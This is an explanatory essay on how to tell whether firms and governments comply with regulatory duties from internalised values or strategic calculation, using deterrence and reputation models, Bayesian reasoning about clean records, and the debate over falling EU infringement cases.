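# Telling Internalised from Strategic Compliance with Regulatory Duties

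## What separates internalised from strategic compliance?

Regulatory compliance means meeting a duty that the law places on a firm, a public body or a state. Organisations comply for different reasons, and the reasons matter because some can disappear while others stay. For example, two chemical plants on the same river might each have a permit that limits what they may discharge. Inspectors visit both every few months, and the plants have identical records, with no permit breaches in ten years. If the visits stopped, the first plant would go on treating its waste water, but the second would shut its treatment works within the year because treatment is expensive and nobody would notice.

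A regulatory duty is an obligation that a statute, a regulator's rule or a licence creates. A violation is a failure to meet that duty, whether or not anyone finds out. In *Compliance*, Parker and Nielsen take the core meaning of compliance to be behaviour that obeys a regulatory obligation. They note that many researchers use a looser meaning and study how firms and inspectors settle what a rule requires in practice. The core meaning is enough for the two plants because their permits state a number.

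Internalised compliance is obeying a duty because the organisation's own values, routines or skills lead it to, so it would continue if outside pressure ended. Strategic compliance is obeying because present penalties, rewards or costs make it worthwhile, so it would stop if they changed enough. Both definitions are hard to apply because they depend on what an organisation would do under different circumstances. Neither term implies wrongdoing. A plant that complies strategically breaks no law, and a regulator that has the resources to keep visiting it has little reason to object.

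### The calculating firm

The second plant fits economists' simple deterrence model, in which a firm obeys when the expected penalty outweighs what it would gain by disobeying. *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz, 1997) traces this model from Jeremy Bentham to the economist Gary Becker. Suppose that treatment costs £200,000 a year, that the fine for going without is £1 million, and that inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of catching a year's illegal discharge. The expected fine is £400,000, so the plant treats its water. If inspectors visit less often and the chance of detection falls to 10 per cent, the expected fine drops to £100,000 and the plant stops treating its water.

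In 1984, Robert Kagan and John Scholz called this sort of firm an "amoral calculator", and the name has lasted. They distinguished it from two other kinds of law-breaker, the firm whose managers refuse on principle to follow a rule they think unreasonable, and the firm too badly run to obey reliably. A bigger fine is the natural response to a calculator but a much less obvious one to an incompetent firm.

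Scholz came to think that the deterrence model holds in only a small range of cases. The model assumes that firms are fully informed and maximise their gains, that the law defines misconduct unambiguously, that legal punishment is the main reason to obey, and that agencies detect and punish as well as their resources allow. His research on American workplaces did not fit the model. Plants became safer after an inspection that ended in a penalty, but the size of the penalty made little difference, although it would be expected to matter if managers were weighing expected fines.

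### Other reasons to obey

In social psychology, Kelman's (1958) *Compliance, identification, and internalization* distinguishes three ways in which people accept influence from others. In compliance, which has a narrower meaning here than in regulation, a person wants to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, he adopts the behaviour because it belongs to a relationship or role that is part of how he sees himself, as when a trainee picks up the habits of the profession he hopes to join. In internalisation, he adopts the behaviour because it fits values he already holds.

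The scheme is useful for regulation because each process produces behaviour that persists under different conditions. Looking back on the theory in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) writes that behaviour based on compliance tends to appear only where the influencing party can observe it. Behaviour based on identification persists unobserved, but only while the person has the relationship in mind. Internalised behaviour appears whenever the values behind it are relevant to the issue. Kelman tested these predictions on college students in an experiment published with the theory.

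Strategic compliance is close to what Kelman called compliance, and internalised compliance overlaps with his internalisation. Kelman's identification falls between the two and doesn't fit neatly with either. For example, a plant's managers might treat its water because they see themselves as members of a responsible trade and value the good opinion of their trade association. They would behave well even on a night when no inspector could come, but they might behave quite differently five years after leaving the association.

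Kelman cautioned that internalisation does not make behaviour unconditional. An internalised value can be outweighed by other values or by the demands of the situation. A plant whose managers sincerely object to pollution may still pollute to avoid bankruptcy. In *Processes of Opinion Change* (1961), Kelman also observed that people who internalise advice usually alter it to suit their own circumstances. A firm that had internalised a rule's purpose might then depart from its letter where the letter did no good, and incur a violation that a calculating firm would have avoided. A clean record is therefore not always better evidence of internalisation than a record with violations.

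The most used typology for firms comes from Winter and May's (2001) study of Danish farmers, *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. They distinguished calculated, normative and social motives, and in their data normative and social motives mattered as much as calculated ones. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, defines calculated motives as fear of detection and sanction, and social motives as the wish for the respect and approval of people who matter to the firm. Normative motives combine a sense of moral duty to comply with agreement that the particular regulation is legitimate.

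Winter and May added two conditions that are not motives: awareness of the rule and the capacity to follow it. A farmer who has never heard of a limit on manure may exceed it with a clear conscience. Parker and Nielsen point out that people can also obey a rule they do not know, because someone else has built it into the standard practice of the trade. They add that the money and expertise that help a firm comply also help it evade the rule or fight the regulator.

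It helps to write the motives as a sum. Let *c* be the yearly cost of obeying, *p* the chance of getting caught, *F* the fine, *s* the value the firm places on other people's approval, and *m* the weight it gives to the duty itself. A firm that knows the rule and is able to follow it obeys when

*c* < *pF* + *s* + *m*.

For the amoral calculator, *s* and *m* are zero. Sutinen and Kuperan (1999), in *A socio-economic theory of regulatory compliance*, built a model of this wider kind. They added moral obligation and social influence to the usual costs and revenues of breaking the law because they held that deterrence alone only partly explains compliance. The sum is crude, and it treats the motives as if they never affected one another. But removing the inspectors reduces *pF* to zero and leaves *s* in place, so "would comply without inspectors" and "has internalised the duty" are different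 claims. Parker and Nielsen call compliance that would happen without any enforcement "spontaneous compliance", and they list among its causes customers, investors and neighbours who expect obedience. A plant that treats its water because its largest customer insists on it is complying spontaneously but also strategically, since it would stop if the customer went elsewhere.

### What it means for an organisation to internalise a duty

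Kelman wrote about individuals, and a company has no single mind that could internalise a value. Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, in *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, defend applying an individual-level model of behaviour to organisations on the ground that the individuals inside them have to change before the whole can. That is partly true, but an organisation's conduct does not always match its members' values. Scrupulous employees can jointly produce illegal discharges if the bonus scheme pays for output alone. An indifferent workforce can still run a clean plant if the control system prevents production from starting until the treatment works is on.

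In an organisation, internalised compliance has to outlast the people who work there. The first plant might have a rule that no investment proposal reaches the board without a discharge assessment, and a maintenance routine that operators follow without thinking about the permit. It might also have a chemist whose job is to watch the outflow and who can halt a batch, and a treatment budget that is not reconsidered each time profits dip. All of this would remain if the managing director were replaced. If the clean record depended on one conscientious director and ended when she retired, the company had not internalised the duty, although she had.

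In Parker's account, firms reach that point in three stages. They first commit themselves to respond to the duty, then acquire specialised skills and knowledge, and then build the purpose into how the organisation runs. Insiders such as environmental managers, in-house lawyers and compliance officers do much of the work, but she argues that outsiders have to keep up the pressure at each stage if management is to respond properly. This complicates the definitions. If regulators and campaigners have to keep pushing the firm from one stage to the next, a duty can stay half internalised for a long time, and the same pressure that produces internalised compliance also makes it hard to tell whether the firm has reached it. A firm may also appoint an environmental manager without giving them any authority, which organisational researchers call symbolic adoption, and from outside this looks much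 the same as internalised compliance.

Routines and skills should be treated separately from values, because a firm can have either without the other. Learned practice is the stock of skills and routines that an organisation acquires by complying and that makes later compliance easier. Ten years after installing its treatment works under threat of prosecution, a plant has trained operators, reliable suppliers and a schedule built around treatment, so *c* in the sum has fallen. Scholz adds that busy managers stay with familiar arrangements that are good enough rather than continually maximising. Nobody reconsiders whether to treat the water, so treatment continues, and it would continue for some time after inspections ended. This counts as internalised compliance under the definition above, since the organisation's own routines sustain it, even if nobody at the plant cares about the river.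 The difference between routines and values would probably show when something forces managers to reconsider, such as a jump in energy prices that makes the treatment works a target for savings, or a new duty for which the old skills are no use.

Learned practice also differs from a favourable environment, in which outside conditions keep the cost of complying low. If treatment is cheap because chemicals are cheap this decade, *c* is low for every plant on the river and will rise for all of them when chemical prices do.

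The opposite combination, values without the means to act on them, is probably common. Scholz's explanation for the puzzle about penalties was that an inspection draws managers' attention to hazards they would have wanted to remove anyway, had they noticed them. Such managers want to comply but rely on inspectors to remind them. If inspections stopped, their firm's record would worsen much as the calculator's would, but through neglect. So a collapse in compliance after inspections end shows that the compliance depended on them, but not whether the managers were cynical or merely distracted.

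### The objection from mixed motives

No real firm is purely one plant or the other. Kelman defined his three processes as pure cases but said that in practice they generally occur together. Parker, following the regulatory theorists Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, holds that a single firm can have several motives at once and that they can conflict. A plant manager may dislike pollution, fear the inspector and want the neighbours to think well of him, and may not know which of these motives led him to buy the filters. Etienne's *The Impact of Regulatory Policy on Individual Behaviour* uses goal-framing theory to explain how different motives act together on one decision. On that theory, one goal dominates at any moment while the others strengthen or weaken it, and a change of situation can reorder them.

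If that is right, sorting firms into internalised and strategic compliers looks hopeless. Some scholars have stopped classifying compliance by motive altogether. The *Conceptual Glossary* to *Can the Public Be Trusted*, a 2025 book by the legal scholar Yuval Feldman, generally treats voluntary compliance as compliance without regulatory coercion, because intrinsic motivation is so hard to establish objectively. This makes the category usable, but it groups plants that comply to satisfy a demanding customer with plants whose managers comply out of conscience.

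A better reply is to keep the distinction but ask how much of a firm's compliance would survive a given change, rather than which motive the firm has. Suppose *c* is £200,000, *s* is £150,000 and *m* is £100,000. The plant would carry on if inspections ended, because *s* and *m* add up to £250,000, which still exceeds the cost. It would stop if the neighbours lost interest as well, or if treatment came to cost £300,000. Across a thousand plants, we can then estimate what proportion would go on treating their water without inspectors, and what smaller proportion would do so without inspectors or neighbours, without deciding whether any plant is "really" internalised.

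This reply seems to me-free of mystery, but it does not abolish motive.

Motive still matters because regulators cannot try out every change in advance. To predict how firms would respond to an untested change, regulators need some idea of why firms obey now. Removing one pressure may also alter the other factors in a firm's decision to comply, for instance if managers take the end of inspections as a sign that the duty no longer matters.

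### Where inspections can safely end

Regulators have a practical interest in this distinction because inspectors are expensive. Feldman (2025), in *Can Governments Trust Their Citizens?*, describes the dilemma as whether to trust people to do the right thing or to make sure that they do it, and observes that governments have usually chosen the second as safer. However, *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* argues that enforcement resources are so limited that society has to rely on people who comply willingly, and that coercion secures obedience only in the short term.

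*Building Better Compliance* cites a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the 1940s, that 20 per cent of those subject to any regulation will comply automatically and 5 per cent will try to evade it. These figures are an administrator's impression, but if they are roughly right, the regulator's problem lies mostly with the 75 per cent in between.

A regulator can safely save money by no longer visiting the first plant, but if it stops visiting the second, the river will be polluted. Both plants have clean records, so a regulator that sends inspectors only to firms with past violations would leave both alone. A study by the criminologist Hunter, reported in *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026), gives some reason to question that approach. Using British environmental enforcement data from 2010 to 2021, Hunter found that compliant firms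 differed from offenders on several financial indicators. He asked whether regulators should turn some of their attention to compliant firms before they first offend, if anyone can spot the danger in time.

Even if regulators knew every firm's motives, they could not decide where to cut inspections on that basis alone, because inspectors also catch honest mistakes. Scholz would have regulators consider how likely a firm's error is to cause harm, how much an outside monitor could reduce that risk, what the monitoring costs, and whether anyone could undo or compensate for the damage. By that reasoning, a nuclear operator with impeccable values still needs inspectors, and a regulator unsure which plants have internalised their duties should first cut visits where a wrong guess would be easiest to put right.

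## Why can a falling violation rate not show which of the two is at work?

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 plants like the two on the river, and the number of permit breaches it records falls by more than half over a few years. Either fewer plants are breaking their permits or inspectors are catching fewer of those that do. Someone has to find out which before asking about the plants' motives.

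### Conduct and detection

At the start, 30 per cent of the 1,000 plants break their permits and inspectors catch half of the violators, so the regulator records 150 violations. Some years later it records 60. If inspectors still catch half, then 120 plants are in breach and the true violation rate has fallen to 12 per cent. But the regulator would also record 60 violations if 300 plants were still in breach and inspectors caught only a fifth of them. Conduct might even have got worse, since the regulator would record the same number if 600 plants were in breach and inspectors caught a tenth of them.

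The recorded violation rate is the number of violations that an authority finds and records, divided by the number of bodies it regulates. Here it falls from 15 to 6 per cent. This rate equals the true violation rate multiplied by the detection rate, so it cannot determine either one on its own. The same problem affects the European Union's falling count of infringement cases against its member states. The recorded rate can also rise when plants are behaving better. If better inspection raised detection to 80 per cent while the true rate fell to 25 per cent, the regulator would record 200 violations instead of 150.

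Detection depends on which plants inspectors visit as well as how often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at one group of plants, and required the extra visits to be assigned at random. The plants became only slightly more compliant, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. They estimate that when the regulator chose, half the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. So an agency that switched from targeted to random visits, perhaps to prevent favouritism, would probably catch fewer of its worst offenders with the same number of inspectors, and its records would look better even if no plant had cleaned up.

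### Estimating the violations that inspectors miss

Economists have tried to estimate how many violations go undetected. Detection-controlled estimation jointly fits one equation for whether a violation occurs and another for whether it is detected. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) applies this method to more than a thousand reactor inspections and examines how detection rates varied among inspectors. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) discusses the method more fully.

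The later work on tax is a good place to see how it operates. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, used American audits from 1982 and 1985. One equation gives the amount of income that a taxpayer hides, depending on income, occupation and other characteristics. The other gives the fraction that an examiner finds, depending on the examiner's grade, the complexity of the return and, for examiners with at least 15 cases, who the examiner was. If an examiner finds nothing on a return, either the taxpayer was honest or the examiner missed something:

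P(nothing found) = P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(not detected).

The method then finds the values that make the actual audit results most likely. This can work because taxpayers and examiners vary separately. If one examiner regularly finds more than a colleague on similar returns, the difference presumably lies with the examiners.

The average examiner found about half of the evasion in both years, so each dollar detected corresponded to almost two dollars of evasion. Differences among examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion across returns as differences among taxpayers did.

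Feinstein advised caution about the figure of one half. In one version of the model, the average rates of evasion and detection enter as multipliers, so the data determine only their product, as with the 60 records. Other mathematical forms formally avoid this problem, but absolute levels are still harder to estimate than differences between examiners. Another reason for caution is that the results had examiners missing a larger share of overstated deductions than of hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail and tax officials generally think they are easier to catch. One remedy would be to give a set of reference cases to a few outstanding examiners and use their findings to calibrate everyone else's. The river regulator could do something similar by sending its best inspectors to a random sample of plants.

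Even a perfect correction for detection would not reveal motive, as one of the tax results illustrates. A group of prominent professionals, including judges, lawyers and government administrators, was more likely than average to evade in 1982 but less likely in 1985. Feinstein suggested that changes in the tax law might have closed grey areas the group had been using, or that changes in the economy might have altered its psychological propensity to evade. The estimated fall in evasion fits both explanations, so it cannot show whether the rules or the people changed.

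### Three ways to reach 12 per cent

Assume from here on that inspectors miss nothing, and that the true violation rate really has dropped from 30 to 12 per cent. A shorter version of the earlier sum is enough to show how that could happen. The expected fine and the approval of outsiders both come from outside the plant, so let *s* now stand for the two together. Let *m* stand for the cost that the plant will bear unprompted. Learned practice can go in with *m*, because an operator who has learned to save £10,000 on treatment makes the same difference as a manager willing to spend £10,000 more. A plant then complies if

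*c* ≤ *s* + *m*,

where *c* is the cost of complying before any such saving.

Suppose that plants' treatment costs are spread evenly from £0 to £100,000 a year. Every plant would spend up to £30,000 a year on treatment without outside pressure, and that pressure makes it willing to spend up to £40,000 more. Plants whose treatment costs up to £70,000 a year therefore comply, and the other 30 per cent violate.

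The violation rate would fall to 12 per cent if *m* rose from 30 to 48, because managers had come to care about the river or operators had become better at their work. Plants would then comply at any cost up to 88. The limit would also be 88 if *s* rose from 40 to 58, perhaps because the regulator had raised its fines or a newspaper had begun to publish the names of polluters. The rate would also fall to 12 per cent if the price of chemicals fell by about a fifth, so that costs ran from 0 to 79.5. Plants would be no more willing to pay than before and the limit would still be 70, but that would be enough for 88 per cent of them.

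The range of costs could also shrink because the 205 plants with the most expensive treatment had closed. The violation rate among the remaining plants would then be 12 per cent, even though none of them had changed its conduct.

Even with accurate violation records, a researcher would see the same fall from 30 to 12 per cent in each of these cases, and so could not tell them apart from the records alone. A longer run of records would help only if something else changed during that period.

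### Taking the pressure away

A withdrawal test compares conduct before and after an outside pressure ends. Researchers have run such tests in practice, and setting *s* to zero simulates one in the model. The last column of the table shows a different test, in which the pressure returns to its former level in each story and costs again range from 0 to 100.

| What changed | Violations now | Violations with no outside pressure | Violations with pressure back and costs at 0–100 |
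|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting position) | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Plants bear more unprompted (*m* = 48) | 12% | 52% | 12% |
| Outside pressure is heavier (*s* = 58) | 12% | 70% | 12% |
| Complying is cheaper (costs 0–79.5) | 12% | 62% | 30% |

If heavier pressure caused the improvement, removing all pressure raises violations to 70 per cent, the same level as if it had been removed before the improvement began. If the plants had instead become willing to do more to comply without pressure, violations rise only to 52 per cent. The 18-point difference measures what the plants have internalised since the start.

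Cheaper chemicals leave *m* unchanged, but violations now rise to 62 per cent instead of 70, so a researcher comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that the plants had internalised the duty a little. With the pressure gone, 38 per cent of plants comply, and multiplying that share by the top of the cost range gives *m*, the amount they will bear unprompted. A researcher who has measured costs and knows that they stop at 79.5 gets the correct answer, 30, while one who still believes that they run up to 100 gets 38.

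A mixture of causes is even harder to identify, and probably more common. If *m* and *s* each rose by 6 while the top of the cost range fell to about 93, violations would again be 12 per cent under pressure and would rise to about 61 per cent when the pressure ended. Cheap chemicals alone would produce almost the same rates, so only the cost figures could distinguish that case from this one, in which the plants have internalised something.

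When costs go back to their old range and the pressure is in place, only the plants that had gained from cheap chemicals return to a 30 per cent violation rate. This test can reveal a favourable environment, but only if costs return to their old range. If treatment became about 26 per cent more expensive than it is today for every plant, violations would rise to 30 per cent in all three stories. A researcher who sees compliance collapse after a price rise therefore needs to know what prices were before compliance improved. Otherwise, the collapse shows only that compliance has a limit.

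The model ignores the fact that real costs are unevenly spread, that plants differ in *s* and *m*, and that managers often misjudge the chance of being caught. It also omits mistakes, repeat offenders and imperfect knowledge of sanctions, each of which has its own section in the survey *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998). Finally, it assumes that plants react at once when pressure ends, and that removing *s* does not affect *m*, though it may.

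Some of these omissions affect how to read a withdrawal test. Suppose that, instead of every plant bearing a cost of up to 30 unprompted, three plants in ten would bear any cost and the other seven would bear none. Removing the pressure would produce an average violation rate of 70 per cent in both populations. But a regulator could safely leave the three committed plants alone for good, whereas every plant in the original version would stop complying if the cost rose above 30.

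A falling violation rate still cannot show whether internalised or strategic compliance is at work. To establish this, it is enough to find one plausible set of conditions under which different causes produce the same fall, and a more realistic model would include more causes.

### What a clean record proves

Regulators often have to judge a single firm, and they usually start from its record. Under Bayes's rule, they should multiply their prior odds that the firm has internalised its duty by the probability that a firm that has done so would have this record, divided by the probability that a strategic firm would.

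Suppose a firm is initially as likely to be internalised as strategic, and an internalised firm always complies. If a strategic firm would comply 98 per cent of the time under present conditions, it has an 82 per cent chance of ten clean periods in a row, so seeing ten raises the probability of internalisation only from 0.50 to 0.55. If a strategic firm would comply only half the time, it has a one-in-eight chance of three clean periods in a row, so seeing three raises the probability to 0.89. With a 98 per cent compliance rate, reaching 0.89 would take about 103 clean periods.

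Strict enforcement improves conduct but makes good conduct weaker evidence of motive. In the model, a firm with *m* at zero and costs that vary between 0 and 100 from period to period complies 98 per cent of the time when outside pressure is worth 98, and half the time when it is worth 50. A short record of compliance under temptation can therefore be much better evidence of motive than a long record without it.

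Even odds that compliance is internalised are a generous assumption. Chester Bowles guessed that one in five comply automatically. If we start from his figure and assume that a strategic complier has a 98 per cent chance of a clean record in each period, ten clean periods raise the probability of internalised compliance to only 0.23.

Imperfect detection weakens the evidence further, because the regulator sees only the violations that inspectors detect. If inspectors miss half of all violations, the firm that complies half the time will show a clean file in three periods out of four. Three clean files in a row then raise the probability that a firm always complies from 0.50 to 0.70, compared with 0.89 if inspectors detected every violation.

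The calculation also treats each period as an independent trial. But if a firm's costs and the inspectors' habits stay the same for ten years, a firm that found it worthwhile to comply in the first year will still find it worthwhile in the tenth. This applies to the two plants on the river, so their nine clean years after the first add almost no evidence about why either plant complies.

The assumption that internalised firms always comply is also too strong, since they may put a rule's purpose before its letter, and even careful firms have accidents. If an internalised firm complied with the letter of its permit 95 per cent of the time, and a strategic firm did so 98 per cent of the time, ten clean periods would lower the probability that a firm is internalised from 0.50 to 0.42. I don't expect this to be usual, but a regulator that treats spotless records as proof of good character could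 end up trusting strategic firms that are good at calculating when to comply.

### Firms that imitate the committed

The strategic firm described so far responds only to present costs and pressures. A firm that knows the regulator is studying its record has another reason to comply, because looking committed may bring benefits later. For example, if the regulator visits plants with clean records less often, a calculating plant might treat its water for ten years to earn fewer inspections, then stop treating it.

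In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled this kind of problem, in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and people can show they are reliable only through their actions. People then benefit from building a reputation by behaving reliably, and in some situations they benefit from exploiting that reputation.

Two earlier papers analysed imitation in price wars. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a monopolist that faces possible competitors one after another. If a competitor enters, the monopolist can give way or fight. Fighting costs an ordinary monopolist more than giving way, but the monopolist gains a good deal whenever a competitor stays out. The competitors think there is a small chance that this monopolist profits from fighting. An ordinary monopolist will then fight early entrants to pass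 for one that does, because giving way even once would expose it and every later competitor would enter.

In the model, Bayes's rule works as it did for the clean record. While many rounds remain, both kinds of monopolist would fight, so competitors learn nothing from a fight and their belief does not change. They begin to learn from fights when an ordinary monopolist might well give way instead. In one worked example, competitors start with a one-in-ten belief that the monopolist likes fighting. An ordinary monopolist is certain to fight any entrant until the last four rounds, when it might give way. A fight with four rounds left raises the competitors' belief to one in eight, another with three left raises it to one in four, and another with two left raises it to a half.

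With the same gains and losses for competitors, an initial suspicion of only one in a thousand keeps them out as long as more than ten rounds remain. But a monopolist that cares little about the future doesn't imitate and gives way at the first challenge. By analogy, a plant short of cash may reveal its motives sooner than a prosperous one, which can afford to keep complying to protect its reputation.

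Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results in a different way. They defined a player's reputation as what others believe about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. In their model, a reputation is worth more, and a firm will pay more to keep it, when the firm can use it more often and with less waiting between uses. The firm becomes willing to share a market only near the end, when few markets remain. If this carries over to regulation, a company with forty plants and decades of licence renewals ahead has more reason to imitate commitment than a company with one plant, so its clean record is weaker evidence of real commitment. Its conduct at a plant that is about to close would be stronger evidence, because it has less future goodwill to protect there.

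These models fit regulation only loosely. The monopolist builds a reputation for aggression to frighten competitors, while a plant builds one for reliability so that the regulator leaves it alone. A regulator can also change its inspections and fines, whereas the competitors can only enter or stay out. In both papers, a single lapse destroys the reputation. Kreps and Wilson conceded that this fragility makes reputation more powerful in their model, but real regulators usually forgive one breach because they know that careful firms make mistakes. A calculating plant might therefore cheat occasionally and still pass for a committed one.

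Kreps and Wilson also acknowledged that small changes in the competitors' initial beliefs greatly alter how the game unfolds, and they suspected that a modeller could obtain almost any result by choosing those beliefs cleverly. Game theory gives no guidance on which beliefs to choose. A regulator faces the same problem in setting the initial odds that a firm has internalised its duty. If a calculating firm would also have complied throughout, the firm's clean record does not change those odds, and the regulator has to base them on other evidence.

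## When have falling violations come from easier duties or weaker enforcement?

Member states of the European Union (EU) must put its laws into effect. When one fails to, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can open an infringement case against it. The number of new cases rose for a quarter of a century and then fell by two thirds. Some researchers think governments began to break the law less, mainly because it became easier to obey. Others think the Commission chose to overlook more violations. Neither group attributes the fall to governments coming to value the duty more.

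### How the EU pursues a government

EU regulations apply directly in every member state, but a directive sets a result that each government must write into national law by a deadline, a step called transposition. A government can miss the deadline, transpose the directive incorrectly, or transpose it correctly and never apply the law. According to *Why Noncompliance* (Börzel, 2021), late or incomplete transposition accounts for more than half of all official infringements.

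A case begins when the Commission suspects a violation, perhaps because a citizen has complained. It sends the government a letter of formal notice requesting an explanation within a month or two. The letter's contents usually stay confidential. If the Commission is not satisfied with the reply, it issues a reasoned opinion, which sets out the alleged breach and a deadline for correcting it, and announces the opinion to the press. It can then refer the case to the European Court of Justice. A government that ignores the court's judgment can face a second case and a fine.

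Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, compiled figures for the Commission's letters of formal notice and referrals to the court. Letters rose from 95 in 1978 to a peak of 1,952 in 2004, then fell by 67 per cent to 643 in 2018. Referrals rose from 15 in 1978 to 259 in 2004, then fell by 87 per cent to a low of 34 in 2016. Membership grew from 9 states to 28 between 1978 and 2018, so letters per member state rose from about 11 to 78 and then fell to 23.

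The 2004 peak was partly due to two changes that year. Ten countries joined the EU, and many missing notifications followed. Börzel reports that the Commission also began to count missing notifications for directives that were no longer in force, which temporarily inflated the figures. A decline measured from 2004 therefore starts from an unusually high point.

### Cheaper law

Börzel counts reasoned opinions because they are the more serious cases, which informal talks failed to settle. She also adjusts for the growth in EU law and membership. In 1978, nine states had to obey about 4,000 legal acts. In 2012, 27 states had to obey nearly 12,000, which gave them about nine times as many opportunities to violate. The number of reasoned opinions per opportunity rose until the early 1990s and has fallen since about 1994, a decade before the raw count began to fall.

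She argues that violations fell because compliance became easier. The EU had put most of its single market in place by 1993, and much of the law it has passed since then amends earlier directives. A government can comply with an amendment by adjusting an existing national law, whereas a new directive may require new laws and administrative changes. Governments and the European Parliament have also let the Commission adopt more directives. These are mostly technical, and national ministries usually implement them by decree, so there is little occasion for public dispute over the burden.

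To test this, Börzel compared 2,793 directives adopted between 1978 and 2009, including about a thousand that had never led to a reasoned opinion. Her coefficients imply that a new directive drew about 60 per cent more reasoned opinions than an otherwise similar amending one. Directives that the Commission adopted under delegated powers drew about 14 per cent fewer than otherwise similar ones, but this difference was only marginally significant even in the more favourable of two versions of the model. The ten most infringed directives were all new, and the Commission had adopted none of them under delegated powers. One was the 1991 directive on urban waste water, which requires places with more than 2,000 people to collect and treat their waste water.

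The same coefficients limit how much of the decline this can explain. Even if every directive had switched from new to amending, reasoned opinions per directive would have dropped by just under 40 per cent. If delegation had also been complete, the drop would have been just under half. The actual shift was smaller. A much larger fall would need other causes, such as the adoption of fewer directives.

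Dividing violations by all EU law in force can also make compliance appear to improve when it has not. Regulations make up about 87 per cent of that law, but fewer than 2 per cent of them have ever led to a reasoned opinion. They outnumbered directives by four to one in 1992 and by almost seven to one in 2015. If states violated directives at a constant rate and never violated regulations, that change alone would cut the overall rate by more than a third. However, Börzel finds that violations of directives peaked in 1994, with lower peaks in 2001 and 2006, so the growing share of regulations probably does not explain the whole decline.

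If Börzel is right, then *c*, the cost of complying, has fallen, but it is less clear why. An amendment that requires little would be easy for any government to comply with, which makes it part of a favourable environment. But an amendment may also be easy because a ministry learned how to do the work when it transposed the original directive. The state would keep that learned practice when the next demanding law arrived. Infringement counts cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. Evidence of how the same ministries handled demanding directives in fields that were new to them would help.

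Börzel also considered whether governments had come to take obedience for granted, which political scientists call socialisation. She reasons that the oldest members should then obey best, but France and Italy, which helped to found the EU, are among the worst. The share of people in the member states who thought their country's membership a good thing also barely changed, from 56 per cent in 1973 to 55 per cent in 2015. Both tests are indirect, because France could have internalised more EU law since 1980 while ranking below Denmark throughout, and a voter can approve of membership without caring about directives. Her evidence does not support socialisation, but it does not rule it out as a minor cause.

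She rejects tougher enforcement as an explanation for the decline because of its timing. The power to fine governments took effect in 1993, but the court first used it in 2000, when it fined Greece over toxic waste in a Cretan river. Most of the later schemes to publicise poor performers or help weak administrations began after violations had started to fall.

### A Commission that held back

In late 2020 and 2021, Kelemen and Pavone interviewed 24 people, including 17 Commission insiders, and said only that they were interested in law enforcement in general. Their account starts in 2004. José Manuel Barroso became the Commission's president that November, and many of the insiders described the same change under him. He wanted national leaders to support his programme, but when he met them, they complained about infringement cases that his own officials had opened without his knowledge. One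 interviewee remembered him taking wheeled suitcases full of briefings to these meetings so that he would have an answer ready.

Barroso and his secretary general, Catherine Day, brought the cases under closer political control. Officials stopped advancing them in the month before national leaders met. From 2008, a procedure called EU Pilot required officials to raise most suspected violations privately with the government before sending a formal notice. One former official said governments liked EU Pilot so much because "they get off the hook". A commissioner had to approve each file, and officials could now close one without consulting the Commission's lawyers. Some interviewees said that colleagues became discouraged when their superiors shelved, for political reasons, files that had taken months to prepare.

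Kelemen and Pavone call this forbearance, meaning deliberately not enforcing a law one could enforce. They found no sign that it favoured particular governments or parties. They also doubt the Commission's claim that it had dropped small cases to concentrate on big ones. The court generally gives its most important cases to larger panels of judges, but the panels for infringement cases did not grow after 2004. The Commission also kept winning about 90 per cent of these cases, so it does not seem to have started choosing stronger ones.

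### Do quiet talks settle the cases?

In 2014 the Commission credited EU Pilot with the overall fall in formal procedures, arguing that early dialogue was settling disputes that would once have become cases. This is plausible for some violations. A ministry that has misread a directive may correct its mistake after an exchange of letters, and a lawsuit would only delay the correction.

In *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022) describe daily contact between the Commission and Italy through letters, meetings and informal inspections, much of it outside even EU Pilot and therefore missing from the official statistics. They consider this contact effective and point out that new infringement cases rose by 13 per cent in 2020. Condinanzi coordinates the Italian office that works to resolve infringement cases, so he knows this contact at first hand, but he works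 for a government that benefits when the Commission settles quietly.

Kelemen and Pavone accept that EU Pilot cleared up some misunderstandings but argue that its main purpose was to please governments. Career officials opposed it almost unanimously. If a government denied a violation, the Commission could close the file without a lawyer examining the denial. The number of cases the Commission opened at its own discretion fell sharply while EU Pilot was compulsory, from 2008 to 2016, and recovered only partly once it became optional. Kelemen and Pavone think officials had by then become wary of pressing cases, but a real improvement in governments' conduct would also have kept the numbers down.

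The interviews are good evidence of why the Commission changed its procedures, but weaker evidence of how many violations it let pass, because lawyers who had lost influence had a motive to believe that other people were closing files wrongly.

### What would decide between the two accounts

The two accounts largely concern different kinds of violation. Börzel attributes the decline mainly to better transposition. When a government misses the deadline for reporting a national law, the Commission opens a case automatically, and these cases never went through EU Pilot. Kelemen and Pavone focus mostly on violations that officials have to discover and then choose to pursue. Governments may have become more punctual at passing laws from the mid-1990s, while the Commission became more lenient after 2004 about how they applied those laws.

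Kelemen and Pavone disagree with Börzel about complaints from the public, which should be a rough check on what the Commission ignores. They say that complaints grew to record levels after the 2004 enlargement. Börzel says that complaints peaked in 2004 and then declined, and she suspects that people took their grievances to EU Pilot and a similar service for single-market disputes instead. Her figures for the sources of cases run only to about 2010, so both accounts may be right about different years.

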